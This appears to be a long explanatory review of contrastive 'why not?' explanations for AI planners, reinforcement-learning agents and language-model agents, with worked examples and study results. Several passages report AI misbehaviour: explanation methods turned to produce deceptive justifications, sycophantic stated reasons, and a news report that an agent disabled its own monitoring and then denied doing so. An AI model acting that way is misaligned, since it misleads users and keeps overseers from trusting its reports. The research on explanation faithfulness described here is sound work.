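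The researchers illustrate the approach with two planetary rovers that must send back rock data, soil data and a photograph. The original plan takes 53 time units, and Rover 0 collects the rock sample. A user asks why Rover 1 didn't collect it. When the researchers bar Rover 0 from doing so, the new plan takes 63 units, ten more than the original.

In the new plan Rover 1 does all the work, and the user might well ask why. When the researchers require the plan to use Rover 0 somehow, the planner sends it on a pointless drive. When they require Rover 0 to achieve a goal without taking the rock sample, the planner finds no plan. Replanning showed that the alternative was worse, but Fox and colleagues had to work out the reason themselves from the task description. Rover 0 can't reach the soil, and only Rover 1 carries a camera that can take the photograph.

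*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) describes four possible outcomes of inserting an action into a plan. Suppose the train program plans a bus to the station and then the direct train.

| Outcome | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| The planner undoes the inserted action | The user wants the slower train, so the program books it, cancels it and books the direct train | Almost nothing about the slower train |
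| The new plan rejoins the original | The user wants a taxi instead of the bus, and it reaches the station in time for the same train | How the costs compare up to the point where the plans meet |
| The new plan reaches the goal by a different route | The user travels on the slower train | How the costs of the two journeys compare |
| The planner finds no plan | The user wants a first train that arrives after the last connection has left | That the planner found no way to finish, but not why |

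Undoing the action is often the cheapest solution, for example when cancelling a ticket is free. The program can prevent this by forbidding the planner to return to the situation that preceded the action. The planner may still return to the original plan a few steps later, but the user can then at least compare the costs of the two plans.

The comparison also depends on how the program builds the rest of the alternative. In an example from Borgo and colleagues, two packages at a depot must go to different places, and the original plan sends each in its own truck, taking 62 time units. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so she asks why the program didn't load both packages into the same truck. The researchers try several ways of planning again:

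- **From the start, with her loading action as an extra goal.** The planner swaps the packages, so each truck still carries one. The plan includes her action but doesn't do what she wanted. Specifying a time window for the action gives the same result.
- **From the situation just after her action.** One truck delivers both packages in 104 time units. But the program keeps everything that came before her action, even if it is no longer needed. In a variation where one driver starts far from the depot, the plan still begins with that driver's long walk and takes 186 units.
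- **Separately before and after her action.** The planner drops the unnecessary walk, and the plan takes 104 units again.

A user who saw only the 186-unit plan would think her idea much worse than it is. The planner searched for the best original plan it could find, so a fair comparison requires an equally thorough search for the best plan that uses her idea.

### Turning a question into a constraint

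Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, express the user's question as a constraint on the planning model. They combine the original model Π with the constraint φ to build a restricted model, Π × φ. Every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for Π that satisfies φ. An ordinary planner can solve the restricted model, and the program then shows the user the original and new plans side by side.

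To answer "Why didn't you do A?", an agent can add to its model a fact that only action A can make true, and make that fact part of the goal, so the planner has to use A. To answer "Why did you do A?", it can add a fact that is true at the start, must still be true at the end, and becomes false if the agent does A, so the planner has to avoid A. Other constraints restrict an action to a time window or put one action before another. The user can keep asking questions, and each one can add a constraint to the previous model.

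The running example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver pallets. The original plan takes about 20 minutes. A user notices that Tom drives to another shelf after finishing his work and asks why. If the program forbids this drive, the new plan takes 23.5 minutes, because Tom blocks the shelf where Jerry was going to deliver a pallet and has to deliver it himself. Comparing the two plans shows the user that Tom drove away to clear the way for Jerry.

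Planners can also satisfy a constraint in ways that don't help the user. When asked why Tom didn't prepare a shelf that nobody needed, the planner added that step and left the plan otherwise much the same, with a duration of 23 minutes. Krarup and colleagues then required the step to contribute to a goal. The planner met this requirement by having Tom put a pallet down on the shelf and pick it up again, which lengthened the plan to 29 minutes without making the step any more useful.

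Krarup and colleagues chose which questions to support by showing plans to 15 people and collecting 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", compared with about a tenth in the household-robot study. The participants knew the planning model and had the plan in front of them, so they had less need to ask what was happening. The researchers count 151 questions as contrastive, but 75 of those ask why the plan includes an action rather than leaving it out. Such a question doesn't show that the person had a particular alternative in mind.

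To test whether a planner could answer fast enough for a conversation, the researchers generated 840 random questions about 12 standard planning problems, such as scheduling the crew of a space station. They allowed the planner three minutes per question, or six for questions about one of the problems. It found no plan for 86 of the questions. For each problem, the median increase in the time needed to find a first plan was less than four seconds. In a second test, the researchers added up to 12 constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems. The planner still solved 20 of the problems with all 12 constraints.

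On the harder problems, many of the random constraints led to better plans than the original. This can happen because planners often stop at a good plan on complex tasks without finding the best one. The correct answer to "Why not my way?" may therefore be that the user's way is better and the planner didn't find it.

Krarup and colleagues also had 20 volunteers question the warehouse plan. Ten saw the differences between plans highlighted in colour, along with the costs, and gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5. The other ten saw the same kinds of plans side by side without the colours or costs and gave a median rating of 3. Both groups received alternative plans, so the study shows only that people liked the clearer presentation. Some participants also wanted to know the logic or rules behind a decision, which a comparison of two plans doesn't supply.

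The comparison also doesn't show how the planner made its original choice. If the train program calculates the cost of the slower train only after the user asks, the result may justify the booking, but the program didn't use it when choosing the train.

### Correcting the user's picture of the task

Comparing costs won't persuade a user who thinks the costs are wrong. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish between users who can't work out the consequences of a correct model and users who have a different model. Planning again helps the first group by doing the calculation for them. For the second group, the agent needs to find out what they got wrong. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that a robot's plan can puzzle an observer whose idea of the robot differs from the robot's own model.

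*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the user's model. Suppose the user wrongly believes both that the train with a change takes four hours and that the direct train costs 95 euros.

| | Direct train | Train with a change |
|---|---|---|
| As the user sees it | 155 euros | 140 euros |
| After correcting only the fare | 150 euros | 140 euros |
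| After correcting only the journey time | 155 euros | 160 euros |
| In the program's model | 150 euros | 160 euros |

If only the fare is corrected, the slower train still ranks first. Correcting the journey time is enough to put the direct train first, so the best answer is "The train with a change takes five hours, not four." The user still has the wrong fare in mind, but this doesn't affect which train ranks first.

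The formal definition works the same way. Let A be the agent's model, U the user's model and π the agent's plan. Write cost(π, A) for the cost of the plan in model A, and best(A) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. If a plan doesn't work in a model, its cost there is infinite. The user needs an explanation when

cost(π, A) = best(A), but cost(π, U) > best(U).

An explanation is a set of changes to U that bring it closer to A. It is *complete* if the agent's plan is the best one in the changed model U′, so that cost(π, U′) = best(U′). The shortest complete explanation is *minimally complete*. The program finds it by starting from the user's model and searching through possible changes until the agent's plan is the best one.

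Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking also lowers the torso. To deliver a block, the robot picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. The user doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso. She also doesn't know about either requirement, so the tucking seems unnecessary to her. The minimally complete explanation is that the robot has to tuck in its arm before moving.

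A true but incomplete explanation could mislead the user about the same robot. If the robot explained only that it must lower its torso before moving, she would think its plan can't work, because in her model tucking in the arm doesn't lower the torso. She could reach the same conclusion if she heard the minimal explanation first and learned about the torso requirement later. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if learning the remaining differences between the user's model and the robot's can't overturn it. Here, a monotonic explanation would also have to mention that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. It would be longer, but safer for someone who will keep working with the robot.

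All this assumes that the agent knows what the user believes. The 2017 paper takes the user's model as given but acknowledges that in practice an agent would have to learn it. The survey describes later work in which the agent allows for several possible user models or estimates the user's model from the foil. For example, a user who asks why she isn't on the slower train may think it is faster or cheaper than it is.

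The method also treats every relevant difference as the user's mistake. If the program is relying on an old fare, it will tell a user who has seen the new one that she is wrong. An agent that misreports its own model is more dangerous than one that is mistaken. According to the survey, researchers have made the method produce false explanations by dropping the requirement that corrections match the agent's model. A program that ranks trains by commission could use the same search to find the smallest lie that makes its choice look best.

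### "Why can't you do that?"

Sometimes the user's alternative would not achieve the goal. If an action's requirements aren't met, the agent can name the missing one, such as the ticket it needs to board a train. Fox and colleagues point out that it is harder to explain why an action the agent can take now would make the goal unreachable later.

In the warehouse example, a user asks why Tom prepared a shelf instead of picking up the pallet there. When the program makes Tom pick up the pallet, the planner can't complete the task, because both robots are then holding pallets. Neither can put its pallet down until a shelf is ready, and a robot can't prepare a shelf while holding a pallet. Krarup and colleagues give this reason in their paper, but their method doesn't generate explanations of why a task is impossible.

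A program can sometimes prove that no plan exists. One way is to use a model checker, a tool that verifies properties of systems, to test the claim that the agent never reaches the goal. If the claim is false, the checker returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, which is a plan. If the claim holds in every situation the agent could reach, there is no plan. But such a proof may have to cover an enormous number of situations, and Fox and colleagues say that turning it into a short, clear argument is extremely difficult. The survey describes certificates of impossibility that help programmers debug but aren't meant for ordinary users.

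A person needs to know what the obstacle is. The survey describes one approach, called an *excuse*, in which the agent changes the task so that it becomes solvable and offers the change as the explanation. If a user wants a ticket for 50 euros and the cheapest train in the program's data costs 60, the excuse is that the trip would be possible with ten euros more. This is a counterfactual explanation, and she also learns from it what to change.

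Another approach looks for a step that every plan would need. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) first chooses a level of detail that suits the user. It then finds a sequence of subgoals that any solution must achieve and reports the first one the agent can't reach. In the warehouse, that subgoal could be having a shelf ready for a pallet. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to tasks with continuous quantities, such as a rover's position. It looks for regions that every valid plan must pass through and treats reaching each one as a smaller planning problem.

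A planner that runs out of time has not proved that no plan exists. In the speed test, the planner failed on 86 questions, none of which turned out to be provably impossible. It would therefore have been accurate to answer "I found no plan in three minutes", but not "It can't be done".

### Agents bound by policies

When an agent follows explicit policies, comparing its plan with the user's alternative can show which policy the alternative would break. Merhout and Inclezan's 2026 nurse-scheduling system, which gives penalty points for breaking a policy, takes this approach. The user fills in a question template, and the program turns the question into a constraint, runs the scheduler again and reports any policies that the new schedule breaks.

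In one example, a user asks why Howard isn't on the day shift on 8 February. The program forces him onto that shift and finds a schedule in which another nurse, Yanni, has to work nights although she prefers days. It cites Yanni's preference in its answer, which is more useful to a manager than saying that the alternative scores three points worse.

But the answer is also stronger than the program's search supports. Searching every schedule would take too long, so the program stops after five seconds if it hasn't finished and uses the latest schedule it found. Yet its answer begins with the statement that all possible schedules with Howard on that shift would break policies. The answer includes a note that other schedules might break different policies, but the program hasn't ruled out a schedule that breaks none. A more accurate answer would be that the best schedule it found would put Yanni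 on nights. In a survey of 12 people, five wanted more information than this explanation gave.

### What the methods take for granted

All these methods need an explicit model that includes the user's alternative. In Borgo and colleagues' system, the user picks her alternative from the actions that the model allows at that point, so the 55-euro train would not be listed. Krarup and colleagues' method requires the user and the planner to use the same names for actions and objects. Even then, some questions are hard to express. For example, a user can't directly ask why a pallet took too long to get from one shelf to another, and has to approximate the question with several constraints on individual actions.

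The methods also assume that the user accepts the agent's measure of cost, or at least that the agent can tell when she doesn't. If she values an hour at 10 euros, hearing that the slower train costs 160 euros in fare and time won't convince her, and it shouldn't. Model reconciliation could make this worse, because its formal model lets the agent correct the cost of each action. That is reasonable if she has the fare wrong, but if the cost includes the value of her time, the agent would be "correcting" a preference that is up to her.

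Fox and colleagues suggest evaluating both plans by the measure the user cares about. At 10 euros an hour, the slower train scores better, so the program should acknowledge that her alternative is better. A third option may be better than both, but to find it the planner would have to search again using her measure. Fox and colleagues noted in 2017 that, for complex tasks, several planners could minimise total time but almost none could minimise other measures, such as total cost.

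## How does an agent trained by trial and error answer "why not?"

A planning agent can use its model of the task to work out an alternative, but agents that learn by trial and error, through *reinforcement learning*, often have no such model. At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the *state* of its environment, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number its designers define. Over many attempts it learns a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state. Many agents do this by learning the *value* of each action, written Q(s, a). This is an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. The agent then picks the action with the highest value.

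Suppose a drone carrying a passenger must choose between Route A, which it values at 9, and Route B, which it values at 6. It takes Route A. If the passenger asks "Why not Route B?", the drone can answer that Route A had the higher value. This answer is true, and it is faithful because the comparison did produce the choice. But the passenger already knew that the drone preferred Route A, and she wants to know what is better about it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. The value of swerving doesn't show whether the car swerved to get closer to the finish or to avoid an obstacle.

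### Did the agent consider the other option?

The drone calculated a value for Route B, so it considered that route in the same sense that Decision2Care, the medical agent, considered every diagnosis it gave a probability. But the drone didn't look ahead along Route B before choosing. It relied on a value that sums up what happened on training flights, much as a driver may avoid a road that has been slow before without thinking through today's journey.

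Some agents learn a policy without learning values. If the policy gives each action a probability, the agent can report how likely it was to take Route B, but not what it expected to happen there. If the policy lists one action for each state, the agent compared no alternatives when it chose, and any comparison took place during training.

The options are also often much smaller than the user imagines. In the motorway simulation that Amitai and colleagues use, the car scores five actions at every step: turn left, turn right, speed up, slow down or carry on. It never compares overtaking a lorry with staying behind it. Likewise, a drone that chose a new heading every second would never compare two routes. The invented drone can compare routes only because its designers made each one a single action.

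The accuracy of the estimate for a rejected option depends on how often the agent tried that option in training. Agents learn about unfamiliar actions by sometimes acting at random. In the experiments by Juozapaitis and colleagues, the chance of a random action started at 90% and fell to 10%. They point out that explanations need accurate values for the actions an agent doesn't prefer, and that learning these takes a lot of exploration. If the drone tried Route B only twice, both times in high wind, the route's low value may reflect the weather more than the route.

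### Splitting the value into kinds of reward

Designers often build a reward by adding up several things they care about. For example, a program that played the video game Dota 2 learned from a sum of more than ten kinds of reward. An agent normally receives only the total. In *reward decomposition*, it receives the parts too, and learns a separate value for each kind of reward c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

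The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, so the parts are the numbers that decide the choice. For the drone, they might be:

| | Route A | Route B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Safety | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Battery | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Comfort | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | +3 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a *reward difference explanation*. It shows the passenger that Route A is safer and slightly more comfortable, but slower. Battery use makes no difference, so the drone can leave it out, as Lipton's condition would require.

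With ten or more kinds of reward, even the differences can be too much to read. The researchers therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation* as the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. A program can find it by adding advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that of the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 2 and safety alone is worth 4, so safety is enough to justify Route A. The explanation leaves out comfort, which is also an advantage, because Route A would have won without it.

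The explanation also lists the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary. The program adds up the chosen advantages except the smallest, then finds the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size is greater than that sum. With safety as the only chosen advantage, the sum is 0, so the list contains time. The drone can answer, "Route A is slower, but its greater safety outweighs that."

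Now suppose Route A is slower by 4.5 points instead of 2. Safety alone no longer outweighs the delay, so the drone has to add comfort, for a total of 5. Without comfort, the total is v = 4. The time disadvantage of 4.5 is greater, which shows why the drone needed both advantages.

The passenger may not share the designers' weights, as with the 20 euros an hour in the train program. She might also believe that Route B is just as safe, in which case "+4 for safety" won't persuade her. Some planners correct a user's understanding of the task. Baier and colleagues note that this is relevant to reinforcement learning too, but that very little work has applied it there.

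The separate values can also be wrong. An earlier algorithm called HRA learned each part as if that kind of reward were the only one that mattered. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure chest and kept moving right into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have finished the game. The value of moving right included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, because HRA calculated one part as if the agent would fetch the treasure next and another as if it would fetch the gold. The agent repeated this calculation at each step and collected neither. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They prove that the parts then converge to the correct values in problems small enough to store in a table, but the proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

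In a moon-landing game, the agent received a reward for landing and a penalty for crashing. It also received small *shaping rewards*, which designers add to help an agent learn, for flying slowly and staying close to the landing pad. To the researchers' surprise, the decomposition showed that close to the ground, the agent's preference for firing its main engine depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards and hardly at all on the crash penalty. The researchers also noticed that some of an HRA agent's values for penalties were large and positive, though penalties can only be negative. This led them to an error in training that the totals would have concealed.

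Those were case studies by specialists. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on 100 members of the public, using four agents trained to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a moment of play with an explanation and picked which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

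| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| A summary of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A description of its next action | 28.7% |
| A map of the parts of the screen that most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

The summary of rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, where accuracy reached 50.5%. Only that agent had negative rewards, so the minus sign identified it. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. The summary showed when rewards would arrive, whereas the drone's table showed what kind they were. *Temporal policy decomposition* shows both, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025).

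### Describing the expected consequences

The video's better result suggests that people understand events more easily than scores. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds that more research explains an agent's actions by the states it expects to reach than by the rewards it expects. The drone could answer "Route B passes two cranes" instead of "+4 for safety".

The method in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* produces answers of this kind. Its example is an agent that crosses a grid containing a forest, traps and a monster. When the user suggests another route, the program takes four steps:

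1. It turns the user's suggestion into a policy. It adds a bonus to the learned values, just large enough to make the suggested actions come out on top: Q_foil = Q_learned + Q_bonus. The bonus shrinks as the agent gets further from its current situation, so the new policy gradually returns to the agent's own.
2. It simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps, using a model that predicts how each action changes the state. If no such model exists, a separate program can learn one.
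3. It translates the simulated states into terms a person would use, such as "next to the monster" or "in a trap", and marks outcomes as good or bad.
4. It reports the consequences that only one of the two policies would have.

In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of sample explanations about this grid and picked the one they found more helpful. They preferred explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and more information to less. The researchers suggest that explanations of a single action may have seemed trivial because the best move was usually obvious. The survey didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone understand the agent better.

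Comparing whole strategies may also be hard for the reader, who has to know what the agent is being compared with. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) found that complete explanations of a policy generally worked better than contrastive ones when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer.

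The forecast depends on the accuracy of the model, so if the model's training included no cranes, it will predict a clear flight along Route B. Even a correct model can mislead if the program reports only the most likely course of events. Suppose Route B carries a 5% risk of a near miss. The most likely flight has no near miss, so the answer would omit the reason for the drone's choice. The paper also suggests tracking the probabilities of different paths, which would prevent this omission.

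### Tracing causes through the task

A forecast lists what would happen without showing how one event leads to another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds a causal model of the task, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow belongs to an action. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building a supply depot increases the number of depots. This affects how many units the agent has, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. A person draws the arrows in advance, and the program learns the size of each effect from the agent's training experience.

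To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the first variable that the action changes to the ones that earn rewards, leaving out the middle of a long chain. To answer "why not?", it also works out the conditions under which the alternative would be the best action, and reports how they differ from the current ones. In one example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and in the model it would choose barracks if it had three. The program's answer is that a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to destroy more units and buildings. This answer leaves out the number three, which a player would probably find useful.

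The agent doesn't consult the diagram when it acts, so the researchers checked whether the model could predict the agent's next action. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, 86.0% in a pole-balancing task and 56.9% for a two-legged walking robot. Explanations of the walking robot's choices would therefore come from a model that mispredicts its next action more than 40% of the time.

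In one study, 120 people watched clips of the StarCraft agent, and most could also ask "why?" and "why not?" questions about it. The participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction scored two points and "I don't know" scored one, so answering "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |
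| Causal explanation with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Statement of which variables an action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The shorter causal explanation did significantly better than the two conditions without a causal model, but the detailed version did not. Participants found the causal explanations more complete and satisfying than the statements about variables, but their trust in the agent didn't change significantly. Madumal and colleagues say the agent may not have been a trustworthy StarCraft player.

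A wrong or missing arrow produces a wrong explanation, even if the program learns the size of the effects well. If nobody draws an arrow from wind to battery use, the drone's explanations will never include wind as a reason to save power. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a program that finds the arrows itself, but a person still has to specify how to divide the environment into variables.

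### Showing both courses of action

Amitai and colleagues' method requires no causal diagram. It makes the simulated car take its second-best action, then lets the car follow its own policy for seven more steps. A video compares the result with what the car would otherwise have done. The alternative car appears as a red rectangle that moves away from the real one.

The researchers trained three cars that placed different weights on changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes of each car, then judged which of two aims the car gave more weight. In the first study each person saw one type of explanation, and in the second each person saw all three types.

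| What participants saw | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes without an explanation | 31% correct | Not tested |
| Both courses of action | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both courses of action and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% |

The two explanations seem to supply different information. The reward bars show the car's goals, and the video shows how those goals affect its driving. But people didn't enjoy using both. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, although it had helped them most.

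These scenes also favoured the method, because the researchers picked moments when the two courses of action led to very different results. In ordinary scenes, either explanation alone was sometimes no better than guessing.

The two courses differ in only one action, so the car may return to its original path straight away, just as a planner may undo an action that the user inserted. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of different actions instead. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language-model interface to trained agents, goes further by letting a user ask about a single action, a different style such as more cautious control, or an entirely different policy, such as a simple on-off switch. However, the program has to turn a word like "cautious" into numbers, which may not match what the user meant.

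Another kind of program produces a counterfactual explanation by keeping the agent the same and changing the situation. It searches for a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently, such as a calmer day on which the drone would have taken Route B. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied these methods only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

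### Questioning a simulator

All these methods need access to the agent or to its training data. Someone who wants to know why another company's car changed lanes usually has neither. The reason may also lie in what other vehicles did. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, describe AXIS, a system in which a language model investigates such a choice by running experiments in a simulator. It can use four commands:

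- *whatif* makes a vehicle do something else from a given moment.
- *remove* takes a vehicle out of the scene.
- *add* puts in a new one.
- *what* asks what a vehicle was doing at a given moment.

In one scene, a car moves left after another car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn. When the language model removes the other car from the simulation, the first car stays in its lane. When the model keeps the other car but forces the first to stay in its lane, the simulated journey is less safe and less efficient. A third vehicle has no influence. The model's explanation is that the first car changed lanes because the other one blocked its path. Without the simulator, one of the same language models answered that the other car had *made room* for the manoeuvre.

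The researchers tested five language models on ten driving scenes. Another language model rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 5, and used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. The table gives the results without the simulator, then with it.

| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, then 3.23 | 59%, then 73% | 59%, then 73% |
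| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, then 3.18 | 50%, then 73% | 59%, then 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14, then 3.59 | 45%, then 64% | 27%, then 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59, then 4.23 | 55%, then 68% | 59%, then 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, then 4.00 | 50%, then 50% | 59%, then 50% |

With no explanation, the judge predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the next actions, so for four of the five models, an explanation written without the simulator did not help it predict the goal. The simulator improved goal predictions for four models but made next-action predictions worse for three. Each percentage has a margin of error of roughly ten points.

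The correctness scores probably overstate how well AXIS performs. It could write up to ten explanations for each question, and the researchers reported the one that the judge scored highest on correctness and preference combined. A real user would have no expert judge to pick the best one. The evaluation also involved no people, and Gyevnár and colleagues found that the judge marked explanations down for leaving out raw data such as exact distances, which people might not want.

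AXIS did worst when a driver behaved irrationally or a vehicle was hidden. The language models seemed to treat every driver as rational, so they never tested what would happen if one wasn't. When told that some vehicles might be hidden, they either missed the hidden cause or treated every other vehicle as hidden.

The simulator must also predict how every vehicle would react, including the one whose choice needs explaining. In these tests, planning programs drove the simulated cars. If a real car follows a different policy, AXIS's explanation may be good for the simulated car but false for the real one. When there are several agents, an explanation can instead report which conditions for a task were not met. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes such explanations for a simulated search-and-rescue team. These explanations helped people predict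 which tasks the team would complete.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

An observer can build a *policy graph* from many recorded examples of the agent's behaviour, without a simulator or access to the agent. The observer sorts the situations into simple descriptions, such as "holding an onion, pot empty", and counts what the agent does in each and what happens next. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) use these counts to attribute intentions to the agent.

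The observer first guesses what the agent might want. Each guess, or *desire*, consists of a set of situations and the actions that would fulfil the desire in them. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025), one desire for a self-driving car is to let a pedestrian cross. The situations are those with a pedestrian and a crossing ahead, and the actions include braking and stopping. The agent's *intention* in a given state is the probability that it will reach one of these situations and take one of these actions. The program calculates this by adding the probabilities of all the paths that lead there.

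Suppose an observer guesses that the drone wants to recharge when its battery is low. In the recorded flights, the drone heads for the charging station 60% of the time and gets there in 90% of those cases. It recharges whenever it reaches the station and never otherwise, so its intention to recharge is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The observer also sets a *commitment threshold*, the lowest probability that counts as an intention. If the threshold is 0.5, the observer can explain the drone's turn towards the station by saying that it intends to recharge and that the turn makes this more likely. If the threshold is 0.7, the turn has no explanation, because 0.54 is too low to count as an intention. A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained.

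Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried this on agents that cook and serve soup together in the computer game Overcooked. They guessed that the agents had three desires: to start a pot, to add to one already started, and to serve the soup. In one kitchen, an agent never reached a situation where it could fulfil any of them, so the graph could not explain its behaviour. Either the agent was acting without a sensible purpose, or the researchers had guessed the wrong desires. They recommend examining the unexplained behaviour and guessing again.

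A high intention score can also have little to do with what the agent is trying to do. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that the score depends on both the agent's choices and what its environment allows. A drone that always headed for the station but reached it only 54% of the time because of strong wind would also score 0.54. Montese proposes comparing the score with a *potential intention*, the highest score the agent could reach if it always chose the actions that best served the desire. The original drone has a potential intention of 0.9, so it could choose better actions for recharging. The drone in the wind has a potential intention of 0.54, so it is already doing all it can.

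Policy graphs are less useful for answering "why not?" than "why?". They are built from counts of what the agent did, so they may contain nothing about the foil. If the drone has never flown past the station with a low battery, the graph doesn't show what would happen if it did. The observer can report that the drone always diverts to the station when its battery is low, but would need a simulator or a test flight to find out what it avoids by doing so.

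## Are a language model's stated reasons for rejecting an option its real reasons?

A policy graph that contains nothing about an alternative can't answer a question about it, but an agent built on a language model will almost always produce an answer. A language model writes by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text, and it has learned from human writing that includes people's explanations of their decisions. If the train program ran on such a model, it could give the user fluent answers to all four questions. It might say that it rejected the 60-euro train because the connection was too tight, even if it had booked the first train on the page without comparing it with any other.

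Planners and reinforcement-learning agents can also give misleading explanations, but many of their explanations draw on something they use to choose, such as a goal-plan tree or a set of values. A language model's explanation is more text from the process that produced the choice, and nothing guarantees that it gives the real reasons for that choice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may give a coherent but misleading reason because of sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. For example, a user who asks "Why not the cheaper train?" hints that she would have preferred it. The model may apologise and agree that the cheaper train was better without explaining why it booked the other one.

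### Reasoning, explanations and logs

Information about a language-model agent's choice can come from three sources. Suppose the agent has booked a direct train and the user asks about a slower one.

| Source | What it might contain | Could it have influenced the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the choice | "The 60-euro train takes five hours, so the direct one is better value" | Yes, but it may not have |
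| Explanation requested afterwards | "I rejected the 60-euro train because the connection was too tight" | No, because the choice came first |
| Log of actions | The program opened the search results, then the page for the direct train, and paid 90 euros | No, it only records what the program did |

A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before it makes a choice. The model continues from this text, so the reasoning can affect what it does next. But the model may have been bound to pick the direct train before it wrote any reasoning, in which case the reasoning only justifies the choice.

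An explanation requested afterwards can be accurate if it matches whatever led to the choice, but the model may instead write what a sensible traveller would have thought. A log kept by separate software, as in Vispute and Kadam's design, can expose errors in the other two sources. If connection times appear only on the slower train's page, the log in the table shows that the program never saw them, so the tight connection can't have been its reason. A model can also misreport its actions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI found that an agent had removed a program's monitoring and then told the user that it had not.

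But a log can't show why the program never opened that page. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that it is very hard to trace an answer back through a large and often proprietary model. Researchers therefore often test a stated reason by changing the model's input.

### Supplying the missing fact

This kind of test suits explanations for rejecting an option, because they often name something the option lacks. If the program's stated reason for rejecting a train is that the train's page didn't mention refunds, a researcher can add a line about refunds and have the program choose again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this on questions about films and people. The model reads a short profile of each candidate, picks one, and then states which candidate it ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked.

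In one example, the question is which film's director died later, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is given six candidate films and picks *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film, is that the profile doesn't mention the director's death.

Rastogi adds a sentence from another film's profile to that profile, stating that the director died in 2010. This isn't true of *The Hole in the Wall*, but that doesn't matter for the test because the model's stated reason was only that the profile left the information out.

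If the model now changes its choice, the new fact may be responsible, but any extra sentence might have had the same effect. Rastogi therefore also tries an irrelevant sentence of similar length, here about a season of a Chilean football league. Rastogi also adds each sentence to *The Subterraneans*, a film the model never mentioned in its explanation, to test whether it matters where the sentence goes.

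| Sentence added | Profile changed | Model's new choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The director's death | *The Hole in the Wall* | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| The football season | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
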